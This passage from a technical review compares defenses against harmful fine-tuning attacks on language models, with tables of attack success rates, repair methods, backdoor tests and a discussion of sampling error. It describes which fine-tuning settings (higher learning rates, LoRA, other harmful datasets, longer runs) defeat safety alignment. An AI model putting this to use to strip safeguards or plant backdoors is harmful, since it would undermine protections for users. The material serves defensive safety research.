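The default test fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 BeaverTails examples mixed with 800 GSM8K problems for 2,000 steps, or eight epochs. This resembles a contaminated customer upload, although Patcher is meant mainly for open-weight models. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 56.0% for the model with ordinary alignment and 18.2% for the model aligned with Patcher.

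For 200 harmful examples to be within the five-point margin, Patcher's ASR on clean data would have to be at least 13.2%, which seems unlikely for a defended model trained on arithmetic. The team also found that, across harmful ratios from zero to 50%, Patcher reduced the ASR on AdvBench by an average of 59% relative to ordinary alignment. But that average doesn't show the ratio at which ASR exceeds the margin. The team reports that Patcher's ASR rose more smoothly than that of other methods at ratios between zero and 20%, so Patcher seems to slow the damage rather than prevent it up to some threshold.

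Patcher's advantage also depends on which model judges the answers. The main results count an answer as harmful if Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gives it the worst score. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI), the ASR was 51.1% after ordinary alignment and 20.9% after Patcher, a difference of 30 points. When four other models judged the default test, Patcher was still better, but only by three to six points. Patcher's designers take this as confirmation that it works, but it also means that most of the apparent benefit could come from the choice of judge.

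### When the real data differs from the simulation

The Patcher paper varies one or two features of the default test at a time. The table gives the average ASR over the same three sets of requests, as judged by Qwen3-Max.

| Fine-tuning setup | Ordinary alignment | Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Default (BeaverTails and GSM8K, learning rate 0.00001) | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful data from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6% | 34.6% |
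| Harmful data from Toxic-DPO | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca instead of GSM8K | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate 0.00005 | 67.5% | 61.0% |

The simulated attacks used BeaverTails, and Patcher protected the model best when the real attack also used BeaverTails. It lost more than two-thirds of its benefit when the attack used Toxic-DPO, another public collection of harmful answers. Doubling the real attack's learning rate more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) against Patcher, probably because the weights moved further than in the simulation, which used the lower rate. The LoRA result matters for fine-tuning services because many of them would use LoRA to save money.

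Antibody's tests also used harmful data that was fairly favorable to the defense. In earlier work, the alignment, attack and test sets shared some examples. Antibody removed this overlap but still drew all three sets from BeaverTails, so the simulated harmful answers resembled the real ones. Defenses were also much weaker with fewer simulated examples. With 20% of the customer's data harmful, cutting the alignment data from 4,972 harmful requests to 1,000 raised the average harmful score over three tasks from 13.1% to 39.3% for Booster and from 1.3% to 6.4% for Antibody.

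Harmless data affects the result as well. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on a training example and $\ell_{\text{test}}$ the loss on a harmful answer the model hasn't seen, one small training step changes the latter by

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla\ell_i$$

Antibody uses a more detailed version of this formula to argue that harmless examples have little effect on safety because their gradients are unrelated to those of harmful answers. This is reasonable for arithmetic and film reviews. General instructions are more similar to harmful requests, which may be why Patcher was only six points better than ordinary alignment when Alpaca replaced GSM8K.

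Antibody was weaker on general instructions too. With 20% harmful data, its harmful score was between 1.2% and 1.5% on SST-2, GSM8K and a news classification task, but 24.2% on AlpacaEval, another set of general instructions. Lisa, which replays safety examples during fine-tuning, scored 11.4% in the same test. The AlpacaEval run lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

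This is a poor sign for a developer's own post-training, which usually contains far more general instructions than arithmetic problems. A developer could align a model, prepare it with one of these methods and then continue training on less trustworthy data, but these experiments don't test that sequence.

Like BDS, Antibody would probably do little against violations in answers to questions the model wouldn't normally refuse. For example, a model is unlikely to refuse an ordinary question about headache tablets, so a training answer that recommends a dangerous dose may keep much of its weight.

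Booster and Patcher could simulate training on bad medical advice or flattery if a developer collected examples of them. But a flattering answer shares most of its words with an honest answer to the same question, so a model that resists learning one may also struggle to learn the other. There is some evidence that even defending against harmful requests can make useful tasks harder to learn. In Patcher's tests with LoRA of rank 32 at the lower learning rate, a Booster model solved 8% of GSM8K problems after fine-tuning, compared with 16% for a model with ordinary alignment. But Antibody found that Booster improved accuracy on Llama-2-7B, so the effect may depend on the model and the settings.

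## Repairing alignment after fine-tuning

A model prepared for one kind of attack can still fail when the actual fine-tuning runs longer or uses a higher learning rate. Repair avoids this problem by changing the weights after fine-tuning has finished. In the strongest result, models trained on 1,000 harmful examples complied with nearly every harmful request. Training them on a single refusal then made them about as safe as they were before the harmful training. But a second team got much worse results with the same method, and tests of repair rarely measure anything except refusals.

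### Why repair can ignore the training run

The fine-tuned weights are $\theta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta$, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the weights of the aligned reference model and $\Delta$ is the change made by fine-tuning. A provider that still has $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ can find $\Delta$ by subtraction, without knowing the learning rate, the number of epochs or how much of the data was harmful. Setting $\Delta$ to zero would undo any attack, but it would also discard the fine-tuning the customer paid for. The difficulty is removing the harmful part of $\Delta$ while keeping the rest.

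*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment* (2025) resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their aligned values, using a calibration set to choose which. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tested this method on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model they had fine-tuned to write database queries. After repair, the model's attack success rate (ASR) was 2.1%, compared with 15.4% without repair.

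Other methods need a set of refusals, a set of harmful answers, or a patch that the provider computes before any customer fine-tunes the model. A fine-tuning service can easily have all of these. Like the penalties, most repairs aren't available to a developer whose alignment data is contaminated.

### Projecting or deleting weights

For each layer, Safe LoRA computes the same kind of difference as CSULoRA, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$. In selected layers, it then replaces the customer's update $\Delta W$ with a projected version:

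$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{aligned}} + P\,\Delta W$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of the update that lies along the directions in $V$. An exact projection would be $P = V(V^\top V)^{+}V^\top$, where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, but if $V$ has full rank, this $P$ leaves the update unchanged. A useful $P$ must give more weight to the strongest directions in $V$, as a matrix proportional to $VV^\top$ does.

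A projection also ignores the sign of a change. In the two-weight example used for SafeGrad, projecting the harmful step $(-3, 4)$ onto the alignment direction $(1, 0)$ gives $(-3, 0)$, which keeps the damage to refusals and discards the useful learning. Real layers have far more directions, so the example shows only a possible problem, but it may help explain some poor results. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Safe LoRA on three aligned chat models fine-tuned on contaminated data. Safe LoRA barely lowered the harmful score of one model and slightly raised the scores of the other two. It did much better on mixed data in *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), though it sometimes greatly reduced task accuracy.

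Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, delete weights instead. They run a set $D$ of harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and score each weight $w_j$:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies when the model processes example $X$. A weight scores highly if it and its inputs are large. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually the top 20% but only the top 5% for GSM8K.

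A high score shows that a weight is active on harmful text, but the weight may also be active on other text. When Huang and colleagues computed the scores from benign data instead, the harmful score rose by only 1.1 points on average. When they used no data and scored each weight by its size alone, the harmful score was 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting large weights of any kind.

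A lower harmful score doesn't by itself prove that a repair has restored alignment, because a model too damaged to write coherent answers can't write harmful ones either. Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights lowered its harmful score, but the largest amount of noise also reduced its task accuracy to 0.7%.

### High learning rates and long runs

One argument for repair is a weakness that Huang and colleagues found in earlier defenses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at different learning rates on 5,000 examples based on GSM8K, 1,000 of them harmful. The table gives the harmful score, with math accuracy in parentheses.

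| Defense | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% (14.0%) | 80.1% (23.1%) | 77.8% (21.9%) | 79.8% (23.3%) |
| Vaccine | 66.0% (10.9%) | 79.4% (25.5%) | 80.6% (24.2%) | 77.5% (25.8%) |
| Lisa | 55.0% (5.7%) | 64.4% (13.6%) | 73.2% (21.9%) | 77.3% (24.7%) |
| LDIFS | 56.1% (4.8%) | 59.0% (5.4%) | 68.5% (6.1%) | 78.5% (14.1%) |
| Antidote | 61.8% (11.2%) | 65.6% (17.5%) | 65.3% (16.1%) | 68.8% (20.4%) |

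Lisa and LDIFS protected the model best at low learning rates, but at those rates the model learned little mathematics. At learning rates high enough for Lisa to match the undefended model's accuracy, it had lost most of its protection. Training for 40 epochs instead of one also raised Lisa's harmful score from 55.4% to 75.0%, while Antidote's rose only from 61.5% to 63.6%. A tolerance measured at a low learning rate may therefore disappear at the rate a customer's task requires.

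Antidote is less sensitive to these settings, but it isn't a good repair in absolute terms. On SST-2, its harmful score was 52.9% after clean fine-tuning, 61.2% with 250 harmful examples and 64.5% with 2,500. The first 250 examples caused most of the increase and already put Antidote outside the five-point margin used for the other defenses, so its critical count could be anywhere from 1 to 250.

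### A final step away from harm

Panacea adds a small change to the fine-tuned weights $w$, chosen to make harmful answers less probable. If $h(w)$ is the loss on harmful answers that the provider holds, the change of length $\rho$ that raises this loss fastest is

$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

This is the reverse of the harmful step that Booster simulates. Panacea also alters the fine-tuning run so that the final change will have more effect. If $g(w)$ is the loss on the customer's data, training maximizes

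$$\lambda\left[h(w + \varepsilon) - h(w)\right] - g(w)$$

Panacea therefore rewards a large harmful gradient, the opposite of what Booster does. But if one small step can remove the harm, one small step in the opposite direction can probably bring it back.

Nearly all of Panacea's benefit came from adding $\varepsilon$ at the end. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples based on GSM8K, 100 of them harmful, gave a harmful score of 45.8%, and Panacea's altered run gave 44.3%. Adding $\varepsilon$ then lowered Panacea's score to 20.1%.

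Panacea's harmful score still rose with contamination, from 1.8% on clean data to 9.9% with 50 harmful examples and 34.8% with 200, so it was outside the five-point margin even at the lowest contamination level tested. Wang and colleagues strengthened the repair by making $\lambda$ ten times larger. With 100 harmful examples, this cut the harmful score to 5.3% but also cut mathematics accuracy from 16.7% to 8.7%.

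### Adding a safety component learned in advance

A provider can also learn what harmful fine-tuning does to its model and prepare the opposite change. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. Train a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful examples until it becomes unsafe.
2. Subtract the copy's weights from the aligned ones to get a safety vector, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$.
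3. Record each layer's outputs on 128 harmful requests with refusals, and find the directions $U$ in which these outputs vary most.
4. Keep only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions, and add it to the customer's model.

Leaving out a weighting that favors the strongest directions, the repaired model is

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,UU^\top\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

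where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair. The projection is meant to remove parts of the safety vector that would damage other abilities. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on contaminated news classification data, it refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. LSSF raised this to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. RESTA, which adds the safety vector without this projection, reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy.

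Zhou and colleagues report that refusals by models repaired with LSSF did not change significantly as the harmful share of the training data rose. However, the harmful data in these tests and the data used to derive the safety vector both came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the repair may be weaker against harmful data from other sources.

Another drawback of adding a fixed vector is that the repair is the same size no matter how much fine-tuning weakened refusals. In the two-weight example, a patch that adds 3 exactly restores refusals that fine-tuning weakened by 3, but it is too weak for a model whose refusals weakened by 10 and unnecessary for one that trained on clean data. When Li and colleagues made RESTA's repair stronger, the share of safe answers from one malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but a harmless customer's score for summarizing dialogues fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

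TRACE trains a single small LoRA adapter meant to repair a model however badly its refusals have been damaged. It first trains the model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary tasks, which weakens its refusals slightly. It then freezes those weights and trains the adapter to restore refusals while preserving performance on the ordinary tasks. These two steps alternate, so the adapter has to work on models with many levels of damage. Afterwards, the provider adds the same adapter to every customer's model.

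The gradual corruption was essential. On one test, models gave 100% safe answers with the full method, compared with 16% with a patch trained only on the aligned model, 9% with a patch trained only on the most corrupted model, and 9.6% with no defense.

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. After the repair, models trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples alone gave only safe answers, and models trained on 500 harmful examples alongside an ordinary task gave safe answers 94% to 100% of the time. Task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models' scores. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to each customer's model took less than half a second.

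TRACE also kept at least 98.7% of answers safe when the customer's run lasted 30 epochs instead of five. The tests didn't vary the learning rate, although the *Antidote* results suggest that a defense is likely to fail when the learning rate changes.

### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang and colleagues use the simplest method, training the damaged model for ten epochs on one example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and receives a short refusal. The table shows the ASR before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, and after repair.

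| Model | Before | 100 harmful, then repair | 500 harmful, then repair | 1,000 harmful, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 0.0% | 99.4% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 99.1% → 16.4% | 100.0% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% | 99.1% → 10.3% | 100.0% → 10.6% |

Harmfulness rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4.1 both started at 0.0%, rose above 95% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and returned to 0.0% after repair. GPT-4.1's repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

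The choice of refusal affects how far the ASR falls. Starting from 256 candidates, Zhang and colleagues searched for the one that brought the model's answers to harmful requests closest to the aligned reference's while changing its answers to ordinary tasks as little as possible. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals of general requests lowered the ASR to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%.

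Their explanation is that different refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, which are almost opposite to those of harmful training. For Llama-3.1, the main directions of one general refusal's gradient overlapped with those of the whole safety set by 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. They also point out that the gradient of a single refusal has low rank, but this is weaker evidence because, for any weight matrix, the rank of one example's gradient can't exceed the number of tokens in the example.

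They also prove that, under some assumptions about the loss, the number of repair steps needed is at most proportional to

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L_0 - L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

where $r$ measures how many directions matter, $\ell$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed at the end. $L_0$ is the starting loss on the refusal and $L^*$ the lowest possible loss. More harmful training would matter mainly by raising $L_0$, and doubling the gap $L_0 - L^*$ adds only $r(\ell/\mu)\log 2$ to the expression. This would explain why 1,000 harmful examples are hardly more difficult to repair than 100. But the proof concerns how quickly the model learns this one refusal, and doesn't show that its other refusals will return.

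The repaired models were slightly safer than the originals, which suggests that the extra example made them more inclined to refuse in general. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge, conversation and task performance hardly changed. They didn't test the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive caution would be easiest to see.

### Whether the number of violations still matters

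The experiments include repaired models that had trained only on clean task data, which provide a baseline for measuring tolerance. Across three tasks and three models, adding 1,000 harmful examples before the repair raised the final ASR by at most 1.8 points. With this repair, every model therefore tolerated 1,000 harmful examples, the most that anyone tested. That would be about 12% of the GSM8K mixture if the team used all 7,470 GSM8K training problems.

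Repair could therefore make the number of violations matter much less for refusals. But when Li and colleagues used the single-refusal method to repair Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model gave safe answers 100% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 67% after 500 and 13% after 1,000.

This seems to show that the count matters, but each set came from a different source. Qwen3.5-9B gave safe answers 36%, 53% and 2% of the time in the same three tests, so the source of the data probably matters too. When 500 harmful examples were mixed with ordinary tasks, the repaired Llama models were safe only 33% to 47% of the time. In the original experiments, Llama's attack success rate in comparable mixtures was at most 0.3%.

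The fine-tuning recipe may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues trained all the weights at a fairly high learning rate. They also may not have tuned the single-refusal repair carefully, since it competes with their own method. Until someone explains the difference, a provider can't assume that the repair will work after its own training runs.

Before releasing a repaired model, the provider can at least test whether it refuses harmful requests. An audit threshold, by contrast, relies on a prediction about training that hasn't happened yet. If the repair has failed, the provider can try a stronger one or discard the model. This is an advantage for any violation whose effects the provider knows how to test.

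### Backdoors, bad advice and further training

A hidden backdoor is the obvious exception, because the provider doesn't know the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested backdoors using 100 harmful requests, each containing a trigger and paired with a harmful answer. After repair with a refusal that lacked the trigger, compliance with triggered requests fell from 92.7% to 0.0% for Llama, from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen.

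This is surprising, since training on refusals without the trigger didn't stop the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Timing may explain the difference, because no triggered examples counteract refusals learned afterwards. But other backdoors have survived later safety training, and refusal examples don't train against a trigger that makes a model answer in German.

The experiments with LSSF, TRACE and the single refusal don't measure emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI reversed most of it by briefly training on good answers, but the single refusal, which declines a request to bypass security checks, is much less relevant to a model that has learned to give bad medical advice.

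A repair method that preserves the customer's task well is likely to preserve any bad advice in the customer's data too, because that advice is part of the task. TRACE trains its patch to preserve answers to ordinary tasks, and the search for a single refusal favors examples that keep the model close to its fine-tuned behavior on the customer's task.

A developer could try to build a safety vector for another principle, but LSSF's evidence that such a vector can leave other abilities intact comes only from refusals.

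These studies also don't test whether a repaired model stays safe when it is trained on new data. There is little reason to expect it to, because repair is meant to undo damage from earlier harmful fine-tuning. If a few directions control refusals, as Zhang and colleagues argue, later harmful training could push the model back along them. Repair should therefore come after the last round of training, and the model will need another repair if a customer fine-tunes it again.

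## Side-by-side tests and the conditions under which tolerance fails

A provider can't choose among these defenses by comparing their designers' reported scores, because each team used its own models, training settings and judge. Three other comparisons each tested several defenses under a single set of conditions. In all three, at least one defense kept harm low or nearly level even when half or more of the data was harmful. But the defenses rank differently across the comparisons. A harmful score can also stay level because the model was already unsafe or learned almost nothing.

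### From 5% to 50% harmful data

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned an aligned Qwen-3.5-4B for 20 epochs on sets of 1,000 examples, each containing 50 to 500 harmful BeaverTails pairs, with the rest from SST-2. The aligned reference had a harmful score of 35.0%. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Defense | 5% harmful | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
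| Vaccine | 57.5% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Booster | 46.4% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Lisa | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| SafeGrad | 37.7% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| AsFT | 37.8% | 37.4% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Chance constraint | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

The chance constraint in the last row is Entesari and Fazlyab's own method, so this isn't a neutral ranking. They tried different settings for it on this same model and task at 50% contamination, but took the other defenses' settings from the original papers where they could. Changing the chance constraint's settings made little difference, but the other defenses may have gained more from tuning.

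The sweep has no run on clean data, so a tolerance can't be calculated from it. Between 50 and 500 harmful examples, the harm score rose by 12.1 points without a defense, 9.4 with Lisa and 6.8 with SafeGrad, but by no more than 2.9 with the last three methods. If clean data does no more harm than data with 50 harmful examples, Lisa and SafeGrad were both outside the five-point margin at 500.

Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defense at every level. Both change the alignment training, so each started from its own model, aligned for 20 epochs instead of three. Entesari and Fazlyab don't report how harmful those two models were before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the violations caused most of the harm or the alignment runs went badly.

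The order of the eight rows was the same at 50% contamination on AG News, a news classification task, so the ranking seems reliable, but only for this model and these settings.

### Nothing but harmful data

Goel and colleagues compared a different group of defenses by training five models for 20 epochs on 300 examples, all harmful. Before fine-tuning, the models' attack success rates (ASRs) were between 0.3% and 8.7%. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the five models after fine-tuning.

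| Defense | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Vaccine | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Lisa | 63.2% | 69.0% |
| Antidote | 58.6% | 63.8% |
| Constrained SFT | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive regularization | 1.7% | 9.1% |

Adaptive regularization is the team's own method. Like constrained SFT, it limits how far the model's probabilities can move on the training examples, which probably explains the large gap between these two methods and the rest. Lisa relies on safety data to outweigh the harmful examples, and Antidote depends on locating the damage after fine-tuning.

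This test is also the easiest for a method that restricts learning. The data contains nothing worth learning, so a defense that blocked every update would get a perfect result. The test can rule defenses out, but a low score doesn't show that a customer could still fine-tune the model for a real task.

### Harmful data the provider hasn't seen

In the sweep on SST-2, the safety examples and the harmful examples both came from BeaverTails, but a real provider doesn't know what its customers will upload. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) took the provider's harmful requests from one dataset and the customer's harmful examples from another. It also included a run on clean data, so its results do give tolerances.

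Their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, deliberately makes the model unsafe during fine-tuning. The loss on a training token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that token's raw score $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If an aligned model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.01, the gradient is $-0.99$, so training strongly increases that probability. The gradient is only $-0.1$ when the model already gives the token a probability of 0.9.

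1. Train a LoRA adapter, the buffer, on harmful answers until the model gives them readily.
2. Train a second adapter to restore refusals while the buffer is attached.
3. Attach the buffer and freeze it, then train a third adapter on the customer's data. The harmful examples now have little left to teach.
4. Remove the buffer. Reduce the parts of the second adapter that overlap with the customer's adapter, then add the average of the two to the original model.

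The persona vector defense against bad advice works on the same principle. An earlier method, Security Vector, also used a removable harmful adapter but didn't add refusals afterwards.

Ham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on 1,000 examples based on GSM8K. The harmful scores below are averages over three runs.

| Defense | Clean data | 10% harmful | 30% | 50% | 100% |
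|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| SafeInstr | 7.9% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 74.0% |
| Lisa | 14.7% | 29.9% | 49.9% | 64.0% | 73.5% |
| LDIFS | 16.6% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| AsFT | 21.1% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 34.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 53.2% |
| Antidote | 22.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| Panacea | 19.9% | 36.2% | 47.4% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
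| Security Vector | 24.3% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

LDIFS, Security Vector and Buffer-and-Reinforce stayed within the five-point margin with all 1,000 harmful examples. Antidote was exactly at the margin with 100. SafeInstr, Lisa, AsFT, Safe LoRA and Panacea were outside it with 100, so their critical counts could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

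SafeInstr had the lowest harmfulness score on clean data but one of the highest on 100% harmful data, so a provider that compared defenses only on clean data would have picked it.

Buffer-and-Reinforce was also the most accurate method at mathematics, solving 76.6% of problems at 10% contamination, compared with 69.0% for undefended fine-tuning. But its buffer was trained only on answers to harmful requests, so the method would presumably do little against invented sources or flattery.

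Ham and colleagues also kept the harmful share at 10% and increased the set from 500 to 2,500 examples. Antidote's harmful score rose from 27.4% to 56.7% and AsFT's from 23.7% to 33.2%. Lisa's fell from 25.5% to 23.1% and SafeInstr's from 29.0% to 19.0%.

The results for SafeInstr and Lisa suggest that when a defense mixes in safety data, the share of harmful examples matters more than their number. With SafeInstr, 250 harmful examples in a set of 2,500 gave a score of 19.0%, while 300 in a set of 1,000 gave 50.5%. If the team kept safety examples at 10% of each set, the larger set had one refusal for every harmful answer and the smaller had one for every three, which could explain the difference. With Antidote, which adds no safety data, harm grew as the number of harmful examples and the length of the run increased together. For overtly harmful examples, whether an audit threshold should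 be a count or a rate depends partly on the defense.

### Why rankings change

Lisa's results show that a defense's ranking in one paper can be a poor guide to its ranking in another. The table gives harmful scores from three papers that used 10% harmful data and 90% GSM8K data.

| Model | Examples in set | No defense | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 76.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 75.2% | 29.9% |
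| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1,000 | 51.0% | 42.9% |

Lisa removed nearly all of the harm in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues (first row), more than half in the one by Ham and colleagues (second row) and about a sixth in the one by Entesari and Fazlyab (third row).

Tuning may explain much of this. Ham and colleagues tried five values of Lisa's penalty weight, $\rho$. The harmful score was 73.6% with $\rho = 0.01$, hardly better than with no defense, and 26.8% with $\rho = 10$. They used 10, while Entesari and Fazlyab used 0.01. The best value may differ between models, but a bad choice of $\rho$ could be enough to move Lisa from the middle of a ranking to the bottom.

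Settings that suit one task can also fail on another. In Ham and colleagues' tests, AsFT's harmful score was 26.0% on GSM8K and 56.4% on SST-2, where they used a learning rate ten times higher. AsFT was among the safest methods in Entesari and Fazlyab's sweep on SST-2 at the lower learning rate.

The choice of model can make an even bigger difference. LDIFS had an almost perfectly flat curve on Llama-3. On Qwen3-4B with 10% harmful data, it scored 71.0%, compared with 72.2% for no defense. An auditor who relied on the Llama-3 result would have concluded that LDIFS tolerates 1,000 harmful examples, but on Qwen3-4B it had almost no effect with 100.

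The same fine-tuned models can score very differently on different tests. Goel and colleagues gave their undefended models five sets of harmful requests, and the average harmful score was 82.6% on HEx-PHI but 40.9% on BeaverTails. The training examples also came from HEx-PHI, which may explain part of the gap. Results also depend on the measure used. The team's defended Phi-3.5-mini had an attack success rate of 1.7% on HEx-PHI but a harmful score of 13.3%.

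Finally, ranking defenses by final harm can give the opposite order from ranking them by added harm. Entesari and Fazlyab compared their chance-constraint method with Antibody on three models and three tasks, with half the data harmful. Antibody ended with the lower harmful score in eight of nine cases. But its alignment training had given it a much safer start, and on GSM8K its score rose by 27 to 32 points during fine-tuning. With the chance constraint, the score ended close to where it began. Tolerance measures only the rise, although a customer would care more about the final score.

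Those rises also weaken the case for Antibody's tolerance of 250 harmful examples in 1,000, which its designers measured on Llama-2-7B. The newer test doesn't contradict that result, because it used other models and twice as many harmful examples, but it does show that a provider can't assume the result holds for a different model without retesting.

### When a flat curve isn't tolerance

Several methods in these tests had harmful scores that barely changed as contamination rose. An auditor can treat such a curve as evidence of tolerance only if the score had room to rise. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B already had a harmful score of 78.6%. Undefended training on SST-2 with half the data harmful raised it by 12.4 points, to 91.0%. A defense that prevented only two-thirds of that increase would have stayed within a five-point margin, even though the model already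 answered most harmful requests.

The score also doesn't measure severity. An answer counts as harmful once the classifier's estimated probability of harm passes 0.4, so the score stays the same if an already harmful answer gets much worse.

How stable a defense looks can depend on the reference model as well as the method. When Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to safer models, aligned with Antibody, the harmful score rose by 12 to 22 points, although it had hardly moved with their original reference models. They note that their constraint measures only how probable certain safe answers are, which apparently misses some of the extra safety Antibody provides. They also hadn't retuned their settings for the safer models.

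The model must also learn the customer's task. A defense that discarded every update would have a flat curve, since the harmful examples would have no effect. Two methods came close to this when Entesari and Fazlyab repeated their sweep with GSM8K.

| Defense | Harmful score, 5% harmful | Harmful score, 50% | Math accuracy, 5% | Math accuracy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 63.7% | 66.5% | 63.3% |
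| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.4% | 35.8% | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 36.7% | 34.8% | 15.3% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 38.6% | 36.0% | 39.5% | 26.7% |

The aligned reference solved 17.0% of the problems before any fine-tuning, so Safe LoRA and AsFT left the model slightly worse at mathematics. The same failure would be hard to notice on SST-2, where the reference was already 94.0% accurate.

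The chance constraint did better, but the model also learned less of the customer's task as contamination rose. Its accuracy varied a lot between runs, and in a separate comparison in the same paper it solved only 14.0% of the problems. The harmful score therefore seems to have stayed stable partly because the constraint limited how well the model learned the task. An auditor should ask for a minimum task accuracy alongside any claimed tolerance, preferably on a task the model can't already do.

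Small increases in harm can also disappear in sampling error. If the true harmful score is $h$ and evaluators test $m$ prompts, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{m}}$$

With $h = 0.35$ and the 700 prompts in this sweep, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If evaluators tested two models on separate sets of 700 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval would extend five points either way. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the error, because only prompts on which the verdict differs between the models contribute to it. If the verdict differed on 10% of the prompts, in roughly equal numbers each way, the interval would shrink to about 2.3 points either way.

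Variation between training runs adds to this. When half the SST-2 data was harmful, the chance constraint's score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across three runs. Averaging the runs reduces the error from this variation, but it doesn't make up for the missing prompts.

At low contamination, doubling the number of harmful examples in the SST-2 set from 50 to 100 raised the undefended model's score by only 1.2 points. An experiment that can't reliably detect an effect that small without a defense can't show that a defense prevented it.

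More prompts would help, but the number needed depends heavily on the starting score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise at the 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 36,000 prompts per model if the starting score were 35%, and about 2,300 if it were 1%. These figures assume separate prompts for each model. A five-point margin is therefore close to the smallest that many of these experiments can support. But five more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests is a large increase for an auditor to accept.

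### Training for longer

All of these sweeps change the amount of harmful data and stop training at a chosen point. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when an attacker keeps training past that point. They classified fifteen defenses that a developer can build into a model before releasing its weights. Twelve of them, including Vaccine, Booster and the alignment part of Antibody, use what they call anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behavior.

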